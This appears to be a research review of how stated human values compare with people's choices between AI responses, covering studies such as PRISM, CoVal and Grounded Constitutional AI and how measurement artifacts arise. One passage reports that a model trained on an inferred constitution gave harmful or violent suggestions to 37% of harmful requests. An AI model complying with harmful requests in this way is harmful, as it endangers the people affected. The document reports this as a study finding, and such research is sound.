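Even a small wording effect can become systematic in training, because a developer normally writes each principle once and uses it for thousands of comparisons. If "most respectful" makes a judge favor apologetic answers, it will do so across all those comparisons. Developers can reduce this risk by writing several versions of each principle and drawing one at random for each comparison. They can also run all the versions on the same responses to see where the verdicts differ, which is far cheaper than having people relabel everything.

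Varying the wording doesn't help if the principle differs from what people approved. To check for that, a developer could look for pairs of responses where the original statement and the final principle seem to favor different responses, and ask the people who voted for the statement which one they had in mind.

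## Why stated values and choices disagree

People's choices may not follow a principle even when it keeps the meaning they approved. Someone might write that an AI should be accurate above all, then give the top rating to a longer response that contains a mistake. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices imply a revealed preference. A gap between the two can come from the way researchers measure them, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know their own minds, or that their choices show what they really value. The remedy depends on what caused the gap.

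### Four explanations

The person may have poor self-knowledge. Accuracy sounds like a good reason to prefer a response, so they give that reason without noticing that length influenced them. If so, the gap should remain even if researchers measure accuracy better and collect more choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help, although it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required correlated most strongly with their choices, at about 0.6. However, people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, participants also often picked the method that represented them less accurately.

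Stated values and choices may also disagree because the researcher measured something other than what the person meant. If software scores accuracy by counting numbers and names, someone can reward accurate responses every time and still appear to ignore accuracy. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as the measure gets closer to what people perceive.

Unreliable answers could also produce a gap between stated values and choices. Someone who sets a slider to 90 today might set it to 70 tomorrow, and some PRISM participants gave the same exchange very different scores. Random error weakens the correlation between two sets of answers even if the values behind them match perfectly. If random error is the cause, collecting more answers from each person should strengthen the correlation.

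Finally, what people want may depend on the context. A person might want one line about when a shop closes and several paragraphs about euthanasia. No single statement about length describes both wishes, and neither is a mistake. If this explains the disagreement, people's choices should vary consistently with the kind of request.

### Measuring the same attributes in three ways

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sets out a similar list and tests it on PRISM data from 1,396 people. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative, helpful and well written, cover several viewpoints, and reflect the participant's own values. They then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every response from 1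 to 100.

Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these ratings, comparing only responses to the same message from the same person. This removes differences between topics and between generous and harsh raters. Since many people had put several sliders near the top, the researchers centered each person's answers to get relative priorities. (They left out 33 people who had set all seven sliders to the same number.) In simplified form, their model is

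$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{7} (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\, x_{jk} + \text{other terms}$$

Here *x* is response *j*'s score on attribute *k*, and *S* is the relative priority that person *i* gave that attribute. β is the weight the average person gives the attribute, and γ is the extra weight that goes with a higher stated priority. The other terms account for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive.

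The researchers scored each attribute in three ways and averaged γ over all seven.

| Measure | How it scores factuality | Average γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text measure | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Combined measure | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict whether people find a response factual | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

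These figures are points on the rating scale, not correlations. Suppose two responses come from models that differ by one standard deviation in how factual other people find them. Ana's priority for factuality is one standard deviation above the average of her own priorities, and Ben's is one below the average of his. With a γ of 0.85, Ana favors the more factual response by 1.7 points more than Ben does. With a γ of zero, their stated priorities make no difference. The link is clear, but it is small compared with the 52 points that ratings of responses to the same message typically spanned.

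The sliders and ratings were the same in all three analyses, so neither poor self-knowledge nor careless answers can explain why the link appeared with one measure and not another. The problem seems to be the text measures. People found responses with more numbers and names barely more factual, and they didn't find responses safer when they included cautionary phrases such as "seek professional help". The lack of a link therefore shows only that people who ask for facts don't favor responses with more digits and capital letters, not that they ignore facts.

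Participants who found a model factual usually found it helpful and well written too, so a general liking for certain models could have produced a false link. To test for this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, such as the priority for safety with perceived creativity. The average γ was −0.06 for these mismatched pairs, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they analyzed perceptions alone. The link also varied between attributes, from 1.50 for helpfulness to 0.17 for reflecting the participant's own values. The low figure for values makes sense, because a model's fit with other people's values is weak evidence of its fit with yours.

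But the perception measure also has the advantage of averaging many people's views, which reduces random error, whereas a text measure relies on a single count. The combined measure could have helped separate these two advantages, but it predicted people's perceptions poorly, and its γ didn't differ clearly from either of the others. The perception measure also describes whole models instead of individual responses. People who prioritize factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, but some other trait of those models could be the reason, because nobody varied factuality alone.

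Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped plan before fitting their main models but didn't register it publicly. The plan's main test used only the text measures and gave an average γ of 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. They had planned to look at other people's perceptions as a secondary check, but they added the comparison of all three measures later, so the contrast between 0.00 and 0.85 is exploratory. That contrast appeared in all 50 random splits of the participants, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one split, but it still needs testing on a new dataset.

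### Length, and requests for shorter answers

Length had a stronger link to ratings than any other text feature, although none of the sliders covered it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held equal. The figure was 3.69 points for relevance to the user's message and 1.93 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14. Chen and colleagues had planned to test whether features missing from the sliders would matter.

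PRISM told the models to stay under 50 words, so these figures don't show that people would prefer a ten-paragraph response to a six-paragraph one. It also didn't assign lengths at random. Longer responses may have contained more useful information, and a correlation can't separate the appeal of that information from the appeal of length itself. Even so, a reward model trained on these ratings would tend to favor longer responses, while a constitution based on the sliders wouldn't mention length. The resulting chatbots could differ in wordiness even if no participant expressed conflicting values.

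People's written comments were a better guide to how much weight they gave length than the sliders were. Participants could leave comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used software to find requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Someone who had done so in one conversation out of five would give about 4.3 extra points, instead of 5.6, to a response one standard deviation longer. The link was weaker but still present when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about how much weight a person gave to length.

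A request for shorter answers is also a stated preference, and it was a better guide to choices because it named something that differed between the responses. These results therefore don't show that stated preferences in general are a poor guide. A vote for "AI should be respectful" gives a developer little idea whether the participant would prefer the response with three apologies or the one with none, but the participant could probably answer if asked about apologies.

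This analysis was also exploratory, and it doesn't explain why requests had no clear link to the weight of length in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people complain about length after choosing a long response that they otherwise liked. The software was also unreliable at finding requests. A person who checked 222 comments found that it had caught only about a fifth of all requests, and that about three-quarters of those it identified were real.

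Participants also rated how important each attribute was to their choice of favorite response. As Chen and colleagues had predicted, these ratings closely followed how well participants thought the response had done on the same attribute (a standardized association of 0.55), and had little to do with measured features such as length (0.05). Someone who says they chose a response because it was factual may be honestly reporting an impression, even if the response's length helped create it. But participants gave both sets of ratings at the same time, after the conversation, so they could have adjusted one to fit the other.

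### Lasting tastes and weak predictions

People seem to differ in lasting ways in how much they reward length. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, and the weights varied across people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

Identifying these people is much harder. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights of the text features separately, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Real differences between people could still produce this result, because six conversations are too few to estimate each person's weights reliably. In simulated data with real differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.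 A researcher who compared each person's statements with weights estimated from six conversations would find a large gap even if every statement were accurate.

The weight of length also depended on context, varying about as much between one person's conversations as between people. Part of this variation was related to topic. Length added 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations where the participant could choose any topic.

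With so much variation, information about individuals barely helped to predict their choices. A model that treated everyone alike picked the higher-rated of two responses 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, even in combination with other people's perceptions. Adding their requests from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770. A better statistical model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points. However, most participants had never made a request that the software could detect, so the benefit may have been larger for those who had.

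### Returning participants and fiction readers

Stated values and choices would also disagree if people's values changed in between. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although 47% edited it when invited to. The 92% may be too high, because participants were agreeing or disagreeing with a text already on the screen, which invites acquiescence and anchoring. Asking them to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

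Before seeing their old statements, participants talked to four chatbots based on Llama models, without knowing which was which, and chose their favorite opening response.

| Chatbot | Chosen as favorite |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings and adjusted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

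Chatbots given a written description of a person apparently did worse than those told nothing about them, but none of the descriptions tested stated values alone. For half of the participants, the description contained only demographic facts, such as age and employment. For the rest, it was an AI summary that mixed their stated preferences with their past ratings. The chatbots with descriptions also gave the shortest responses, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the two trained on ratings. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found no significant disadvantage for them in people's choices and rankings. Adjusting to the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale to training on everyone's ratings.

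After the conversations, participants ranked the four chatbots and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-ranked chatbot was also the highest-rated only 68.8% of the time. We should not expect a general statement someone made two years earlier to match their choices better than their two answers about the same conversations match each other.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) found what looks like a wide gap between the tastes that readers of fiction and poetry report and the passages they choose. The study surveyed 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each of them choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of 150-word passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, while the best method using survey answers reached 62% to 63%.

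Much of this difference may come from how they tested the winning model. They checked it on the ten remaining pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. Coin-flipping would score about 74% by that rule if the ten rounds were independent. Successive rounds of training resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but the 75.8% is still too high. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose results they didn't select in this way, reached only about 62% from a reader's own choices. The language model o4-mini scored 61.4% both when given a reader's survey answers and when given a profile that another model had written from 90 of the reader's choices. With the method held roughly constant, statements and choices were about equally informative.

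Chung and colleagues suggest that they may have asked the wrong survey questions, that 60 readers may be too few, or that people's statements may contradict their choices. The survey probably did miss a lot. It covered hours spent reading, favorite genres and how much a gripping plot mattered, though plot is hard to judge from 150 words.

### Changing the answer options for language models

Researchers can also study the gap with language models as respondents, which makes it easy to change the answer options while keeping everything else the same. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked two models which value mattered more in every pair drawn from a set of 16. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. The two resulting rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models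 ranked privacy 14th in the direct questions and first in the dilemmas.

These models had to pick a side every time. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) tested 24 models with and without the options "equal" and "depends". Adding these options only to the direct questions made the rankings from the questions and the dilemmas much more alike. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Adding the options to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

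Both shifts follow from leaving neutral answers out of the rankings. In the direct questions, where models gave neutral answers at least 48% of the time, this removed weak preferences and kept firm ones. In the dilemmas, it often left too few decisions to rank 16 values. The correlation of 0.7 therefore excludes every comparison on which the model gave a neutral answer. The change in wording may also have contributed, because the new questions explicitly asked what should happen when two values conflict and the original ones did not.

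The options don't fully explain the disagreement. Mahajan and colleagues also instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the stated ranking closer to the one implied by the model's choices, and for the Claude models it moved the two further apart.

People might respond differently from models to the same options. Mahajan and colleagues set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, which removes the random error found in human answers. A model may also say "depends" because its developer trained it to be careful about moral questions, whereas a person may say it because they are unsure or tired.

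Kirk and colleagues tested how well a model can stand in for people by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. It reproduced the overall popularity of the four chatbots almost exactly. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as best 44.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for people. It ranked the one listed last as best 7.2% of the time, compared with 28.6% for people. Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o, which is old, but finding an effect of order or answer options in a model is only a reason to run the same test on people.

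### How much measurement explains

None of these studies can show what percentage of the gap comes from measurement. The strongest evidence that measurement contributes is that Chen and colleagues found a clear link where there had appeared to be none, without changing any human answers. A finding that stated values have nothing to do with choices should therefore count for little unless the researcher has shown that the measure matches what people meant.

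Even with a better measure, all of the text features, the model and screen position together explained only about a quarter of the variation in how a person rated responses to the same message. The rest could come from content the features missed, context, or random error. PRISM measured people's priorities only once, so the reliability of its sliders is unknown.

Poor self-knowledge could explain the disagreement, but this is largely untested. A fair test would need enough choices from each person to estimate what they favor, and statements as specific as those choices. PRISM participants used sliders to answer questions about AI in general, but rated only a few particular responses. A researcher would have to ask people how they would trade completeness against brevity, for example, and then show them responses that differ in exactly that way.

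## Studies that compare value statements with other sources of guidance

A developer who knows why stated values and choices disagree still has to decide which to train on. A few studies come closer to answering this by comparing guidance built from value statements with guidance from another source. Ideally, the groups would differ only in the source of guidance and would get the same topics, questions, time and help. None of these studies achieved that, and some had no group that compared AI responses.

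### Two constitutions side by side

A comparison doesn't record why someone chose a response. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English, but the annotator chose a longer one that asks what the two words mean. A language model's guess at the reason might be that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

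Grounded Constitutional AI uses annotators' written reasons for their choices as well as value statements. Its constitution had ten principles, five from the reasons in HelpSteer2, a public set of comparisons, and five from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave. The researchers compared it with a list from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model guesses principles that could explain people's choices and keeps those that predict the choices best. That list also had ten principles, all inferred from HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons.

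Fifty-one Americans saw both lists in random order.

| Question | Grounded list | Inferred list | No preference | Grounded list's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| Which should govern AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Which is better grounded in ethics? | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Which could a diverse public accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

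Because the sample was small, the true figure for the first result, 80%, could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%, which is still a clear majority. The last two results are weaker than they look from the percentages alone. Only about half of all participants thought the grounded list was more coherent, and nearly a third saw no difference.

Most of the inferred principles are about being detailed, clear or structured, and none mentions truth, harm or fairness, which are all in the grounded list. Participants noticed this difference, and 37% mentioned factual accuracy when explaining their personal preference. In half of the answers favoring the inferred list, participants said it would produce more direct responses. Bell and colleagues also report that all 70 answers mentioning safety, ethics or fairness favored the grounded list, though their counts for those three themes add up to only 48.

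The difference in topics may have little to do with whether people stated values or compared responses. By a keyword count, 11.5% of PRISM statements mentioned fairness and 10.7% mentioned safety, compared with 0.7% and 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Someone comparing two harmless replies to an everyday request has no reason to mention safety. Bell and colleagues make this point themselves, and it is a weakness of comparisons collected on everyday requests. But developers choose the requests. Anthropic's early crowdworkers deliberately provoked bad behavior, and a list inferred from their choices might have contained many rules about safety and none about style.

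The two groups also answered different questions. PRISM participants were asked how an AI should behave in general. At least one HelpSteer2 annotator gave reasons under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", as if working through a set of criteria. Bell and colleagues say their method is meant to collect both kinds of material from the same people, but they have not yet tried this.

The researchers also changed how the software grouped and summarized principles, and they didn't test a list built only from reasons or one built only from value statements, so the 80% can't be credited to value statements in particular. The test may also have favored the grounded list because participants were judging principles, and principles that people think of when asked how AI should behave are likely to appeal to others who are asked a similar question.

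### The same principles one at a time

Bell and colleagues randomly assigned another 50 people to rate individual principles. Each person saw six, three from each list, and rated them from 1 to 5 on nine measures. The grounded list's advantage disappeared, and the inferred principles scored slightly higher on all nine measures. Personal agreement, for example, averaged 4.57 for the inferred principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones. Bell and colleagues describe only one of seven quality ratings as significantly different, but by their own margins of error, both fairness (4.33 against 4.08) and resistance to distortion (4.15 against 3.97) differed significantly.

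The paper concludes that constitutions are "more than the sum of their parts" and that people respond to how the principles work together. A simpler explanation is that people can object to what a constitution leaves out, an objection that doesn't apply to a single principle. Someone can fully agree with "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and still reject a constitution that has nothing about accuracy. That would explain both results without any interaction between the principles.

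However, the study changed two things at once, because one group judged whole lists side by side and the other judged single principles separately. As with Hsee's dictionaries, people may notice what an option lacks only when they see it next to another. If each person had rated one complete constitution, many might not have noticed that the rule about accuracy was missing. And if people had chosen between two principles, they might easily have preferred "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" to "Use engaging, explanatory language throughout".

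The rating scale also left little room for a difference. Average agreement was around 4.5 out of 5, so someone who cares far more about accuracy than about paragraphs could only give 5 to one and 4 or 5 to the other. Acquiescence would push both scores up. A small sample is a less convincing explanation. The margin of error for the difference in personal agreement was 0.17 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with an advantage of more than 0.04 points for the grounded principles on this scale.

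Some of the ratings are strange. "Prioritize natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" scored highest for moral grounding, at 4.64, while "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards" scored only 3.53. About 15 people rated each principle, so these averages are imprecise, but participants may have been giving a general impression instead of answering the question about ethics. Some principles may also have been mislabeled, because two of the paper's tables assign six of the twenty to different lists. Under the alternative labels, personal agreement averages about 4.52 for both lists, and the grounded principles have no advantage under either set of labels.

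### Models trained on the two lists

Bell and colleagues then used Constitutional AI to train a copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each list. They used harmful requests as the training material and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (62.4% for the grounded list and 62.1% for the inferred one) and on a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%).

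Their answers to 100 new harmful requests differed much more. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the inferred model's. The grounded model tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% of its answers, and the inferred model did so in 37%. This is roughly what the topics on the two lists would suggest. A judge that has to pick the response that "directly answers the user's specific request" will often pick the one that complies with a harmful request. A constitution inferred from comparisons of harmful and harmless replies could have produced a much safer model.

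Some of the researchers' coding is also debatable. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the inferred model described a rumor about a waterproof phone, called it "completely false" and advised readers to check their sources. The researchers coded this response as both misinformation and a harmful suggestion. When asked for a fake story to ruin an actress's reputation, the two models gave identical refusals.

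Neither model learned directly from the HelpSteer2 choices. A language model first had to turn thousands of them into ten sentences, a step that an ordinary reward model doesn't need. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) suggests how much information such a step can lose. In that study, a language model summarized each person's past ratings as a written description of their values, and another model used the description to predict new ratings. The past ratings themselves predicted best, but the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information and did better than demographic facts.

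Since the descriptions and the ratings came from the same answers, the loss must come from summarizing, not from a conflict between what people say and what they choose. A single list of ten principles for everyone probably loses more than a separate description of each person. But the participants didn't write these descriptions, so the study doesn't show how well their own statements would have predicted their ratings.

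### Values cards and Pol.is votes

The main evidence for Moral Graph Elicitation is that participants liked it. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of their 500 participants felt well represented. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the same study, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. The researchers also surveyed their two Pol.is groups of 300 people each. On every question they compared, a higher percentage of Moral Graph Elicitation participants agreed, defined as answering 4 or 5 out of 5.

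This study compares two ways of collecting value statements. No group compared AI responses, so the result can't show that value statements are better than pairwise comparisons, even if every difference in satisfaction is real.

Taking part in the two procedures also felt very different. People might feel better represented after a personal interview than after voting on strangers' short statements, whether or not a developer learns anything from the card that they couldn't learn from a vote.

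One survey question asked whether the values people had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about. That wording suits a procedure in which nearly everyone ends up with a card, but someone who only votes on Pol.is has submitted nothing. The topics differed too. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation chose to discuss one of three user questions, which were about abortion, parenting and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. One Pol.is group could discuss only the abortion question, and the other had to suggest general rules for a chatbot. People are likely to have more to say about a topic they picked.

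Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% said yes. The Pol.is groups had no equivalent, so this figure can't be compared with theirs. In an appendix, they describe the same 89% as the share of people who endorsed a wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can accept that a vote was fair and still think the majority was wrong.

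The Meaning Alignment Institute warns that participants judged only the process, since nobody had yet trained a model on the moral graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. The same caveat applies to Pol.is, where the developer still has to turn the winning statements into training principles, a step Anthropic described as "subjective mapping" in its own project.

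One part of the study did hold the interface constant. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether values from people with relevant experience would rise in the ranking, so they found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. Both rankings used the same people and answers, so the difference came from the ranking method. But this is one value out of 85, and having faced a decision doesn't guarantee that someone's values about it are wiser.

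### Cards written for other questions

Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants selected cards written for another question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Inattention could explain this, but the cards may also be general enough to fit more than one question. One card is about whether the chatbot can help someone find people with more wisdom and life experience, which is reasonable advice for both a pregnant teenager and the parent of a boy who won't do his homework.

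The way the software chose the cards made equal approval rates likely in any case. It collected the 12 most popular cards and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six most similar to their own value. A card from another question appeared only if it resembled something the participant had just said. Someone who had talked about the wisdom of older relatives would see a similar card from the parenting discussion, but probably not one about limiting computer time. The result shows that people approve of similar cards equally often wherever they come from. To find out whether people were choosing carefully, the researchers would have needed to include cards that clearly didn't fit.

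The finding is also in tension with the case for the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are "highly contextual" and that a constitution fails because it doesn't specify which principle applies in which context. If cards about the January 6 rioters suit a question about abortion just as well as cards written for that question, knowing which question a value came from adds little. They could reply that the contexts that matter, such as "when advising someone in distress", are narrower than the three questions and may occur in all of them. The selection test didn't cover contexts that narrow.

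### Profiles from a questionnaire

In a newer study, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined how to give a model a person's stated values. They used a questionnaire that 959 Americans had completed, in which respondents read descriptions of 57 people and said how similar each one was to them. The answers give scores for 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

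The researchers picked 152 varied profiles and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, give advice on dilemmas where values conflict. An AI rater then scored how strongly each response expressed the values relevant to the dilemma. The last column shows how closely the order of those scores matched the order in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model received | Average rank correlation |
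|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.29 |
| Two relevant values to favor and up to two to play down | 0.37 |
| The same selected values, plus extra training for the favored ones | 0.52 |

The third and fourth rows use the same questionnaire answers. Using only the relevant ones improved the match by 0.08, half as much as adding the full profile had. A researcher who found that a model given the full profile did worse than one trained on people's choices might conclude that stated values are a poor guide, even though part of the problem was the irrelevant answers in the prompt. A similar problem could have affected the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study that received written descriptions of participants.

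The best result also combined the two approaches. The stated values determined the goal, and the extra training used pairs of AI-written responses, one expressing a value and one not. People did not choose between the responses in these pairs, and the study had no group that used such choices.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also didn't ask people whether they preferred the advice written for them, because the answers would have reflected other qualities of the responses too. Their measure shows whether a response expresses certain values, which an AI could do while giving advice the user dislikes. The AI rater worked from short definitions of the values, and the prompt contained definitions too, so responses that echoed them may have scored well. When 51 people rated responses written with the selected values, they rated the favored values as only about 0.2 points stronger than in ordinary responses,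 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The match was also weaker for people who prioritized power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because chatbots already lean toward caring and caution. If so, two people could state their values equally clearly, and one could still get responses that fit better than the other's.

### Rankings and criteria from the same people

In 2025 OpenAI collected both rankings of responses and value statements for the same requests. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each looked at up to 20 requests on contested topics. For each request, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking, then scored a set of criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). They could also add their own criteria. Each criterion is a value statement about a single request. For example, one criterion for a question about universal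 basic income was that the response should present arguments for and against it.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether these criteria predict choices between new responses. They recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original exercise. Participants ranked three responses to each request: the earlier favorite, a rewrite that added some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general quality. Each response got a score for the criteria it met. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores also matched the order of the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of response pairs.

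The two figures are consistent if people often disagree. Suppose 70% of people share the majority view on a typical pair. A score that matches the majority 75% of the time will match a random individual's choice 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time. Disagreement between people therefore explains much of the shortfall. In this example, no single score for everyone could match individual choices more than 70% of the time.

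The criteria predicted newcomers' choices about as well as those of returning participants, so they capture more than the tastes of the people who supplied them. A shortened version with at most four criteria per request did as well as the full version, which averaged about 15. These results suggest that specific statements can be a useful guide to choices.

But Hitzig and colleagues report no model trained on the original rankings and tested on the same new responses, so we can't tell whether 60% is better or worse than comparisons would have achieved. One of the three new responses had been rewritten to meet the criteria, which probably made the responses easier to tell apart by score than ordinary ones would be. The other rewrite went through the same number of revisions but may still have differed in length or detail.

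Participants always ranked the responses before they saw the criteria. They may have based their criteria on what they liked about their favorite response, so the value statements weren't independent of the comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the prewritten criteria may also have anchored people's answers.

### Differences the studies left uncontrolled

The table includes two experiments from earlier sections, one by Ellis and Huang and one by Kirk and colleagues, because both compared stated information with people's own choices or ratings.

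| Study | Outcome | What else differed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues, whole lists | 80% personally preferred the grounded list | Source data, topics, question asked, use of written reasons, method of summarizing |
| Bell and colleagues, single principles | Almost no difference | The same differences, with ratings near the top of the scale |
| Bell and colleagues, trained models | Harmful suggestions in 11% of answers (grounded) and 37% (inferred) | Safety rules on only one list; no model trained directly on human choices |
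| *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* | Written profiles kept over 70% of the information in past ratings | A model wrote the profiles, not the participants |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Higher satisfaction than with Pol.is | Task, topic, personal attention and help with writing; no comparisons of responses |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Selected values worked better than a full profile (0.37 against 0.29) | Instructions on what to favor and play down; no group using people's own choices |
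| Hitzig and colleagues | Criteria predicted a little over 60% of new choices | Rankings always came first; some criteria written in advance; no model trained on the rankings |
| Ellis and Huang | Past choices predicted 74% of new choices, written instructions 71% | Instructions always came after the choices; people had to write them without help |
| Kirk and colleagues | 31.8% chose a chatbot trained on ratings and adjusted to them, 17.7% one given a description | Training against prompting, length of responses, descriptions that were not purely stated values |

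## Experiments that separate artifact from real difference

Each study in that table changed both the interface and the source of guidance. To separate their effects, an experimenter must first decide which features belong to the interface, then vary the two independently.

### Where the approach ends and the interface begins

A workable rule is that a feature belongs to the interface if a researcher can change it and still be using the same approach. People are still stating values if the researcher rewords the question, shuffles the statements or removes a chatbot's draft. Researchers can also randomize which response comes first in a pairwise comparison without changing the approach. But a pairwise comparison has to show two responses and ask for a choice between them. If people only notice what a response leaves out when they see a fuller one next to it, that is a result of comparing,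 not an artifact.

Under this rule, forced choice is part of the definition of a pairwise comparison. But some platforms offer a tie button, so a researcher could reasonably treat the lack of one as a feature of the interface.

Psychologists have long had to make a similar distinction. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that which is which depends on the tester's purpose. For example, someone studying acquiescence would treat a habit of agreeing as the trait, while someone measuring political opinions would treat it as an unwanted effect of the method.

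Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with a 1936 study that tested memory, comprehension and vocabulary, using both social material, such as names and faces, and abstract material. The three social tests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, which was poor evidence that they measured a single trait, social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske then treated the three abilities as the traits and the material as the method. Read this way, the data gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary as traits, because the social and abstract tests correlated at 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary.

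For AI training, Ghafouri and colleagues classify a preference that depends on context as a constructed preference, and use "artifact" only for failures of the measurement process. Less would count as artifact under their definition than under one that includes every effect of wording.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns participants to four groups in a factorial design, with one group for each combination of approach (stating values or comparing responses) and interface (usual or matched). In the matched versions, everyone gets the same topics, the same explanation of how a developer will use the answers, and equal time and help. The researcher also randomizes the order and balances the wording so that no statement or response has an advantage.

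The researcher trains a model on each group's answers and checks how often it predicts human judgments it did not see in training. All the figures here are invented.

| Interface | Value statements | Pairwise comparisons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| Matched and balanced | 63% | 61% | 2 points |

The gap falls from 8 points to 2, so 6 points came from the interfaces. As a share of the original gap, this is

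$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{usual}} - \text{gap}_{\text{matched}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{usual}}} = \frac{8-2}{8} = 75\%$$

The result depends on what the researcher decided to match. Continuing with invented numbers, and always starting from the gap of 8 points:

| What the researcher treats as interface | Value statements | Pairwise comparisons | Gap | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
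| Wording, order and position | 65% | 61% | 4 points | 50% |
| The same, plus help with writing | 63% | 61% | 2 points | 75% |
| The same, plus the missing tie button | 63% | 62% | 1 point | 88% |

A researcher who considers the chatbot interview essential to collecting values would report that matching removes 50% of the gap, and one who considers it a writing aid would report 75%. Neither would be mistaken, so a published share means little without a list of what the researcher matched. Researchers should also report the gaps in points, because the share alone can be hard to interpret. It is above 100% if matching reverses the gap and negative if matching widens it. When the original gap is only one point, a half-point change in the matched gap moves the share by 50 percentage points.

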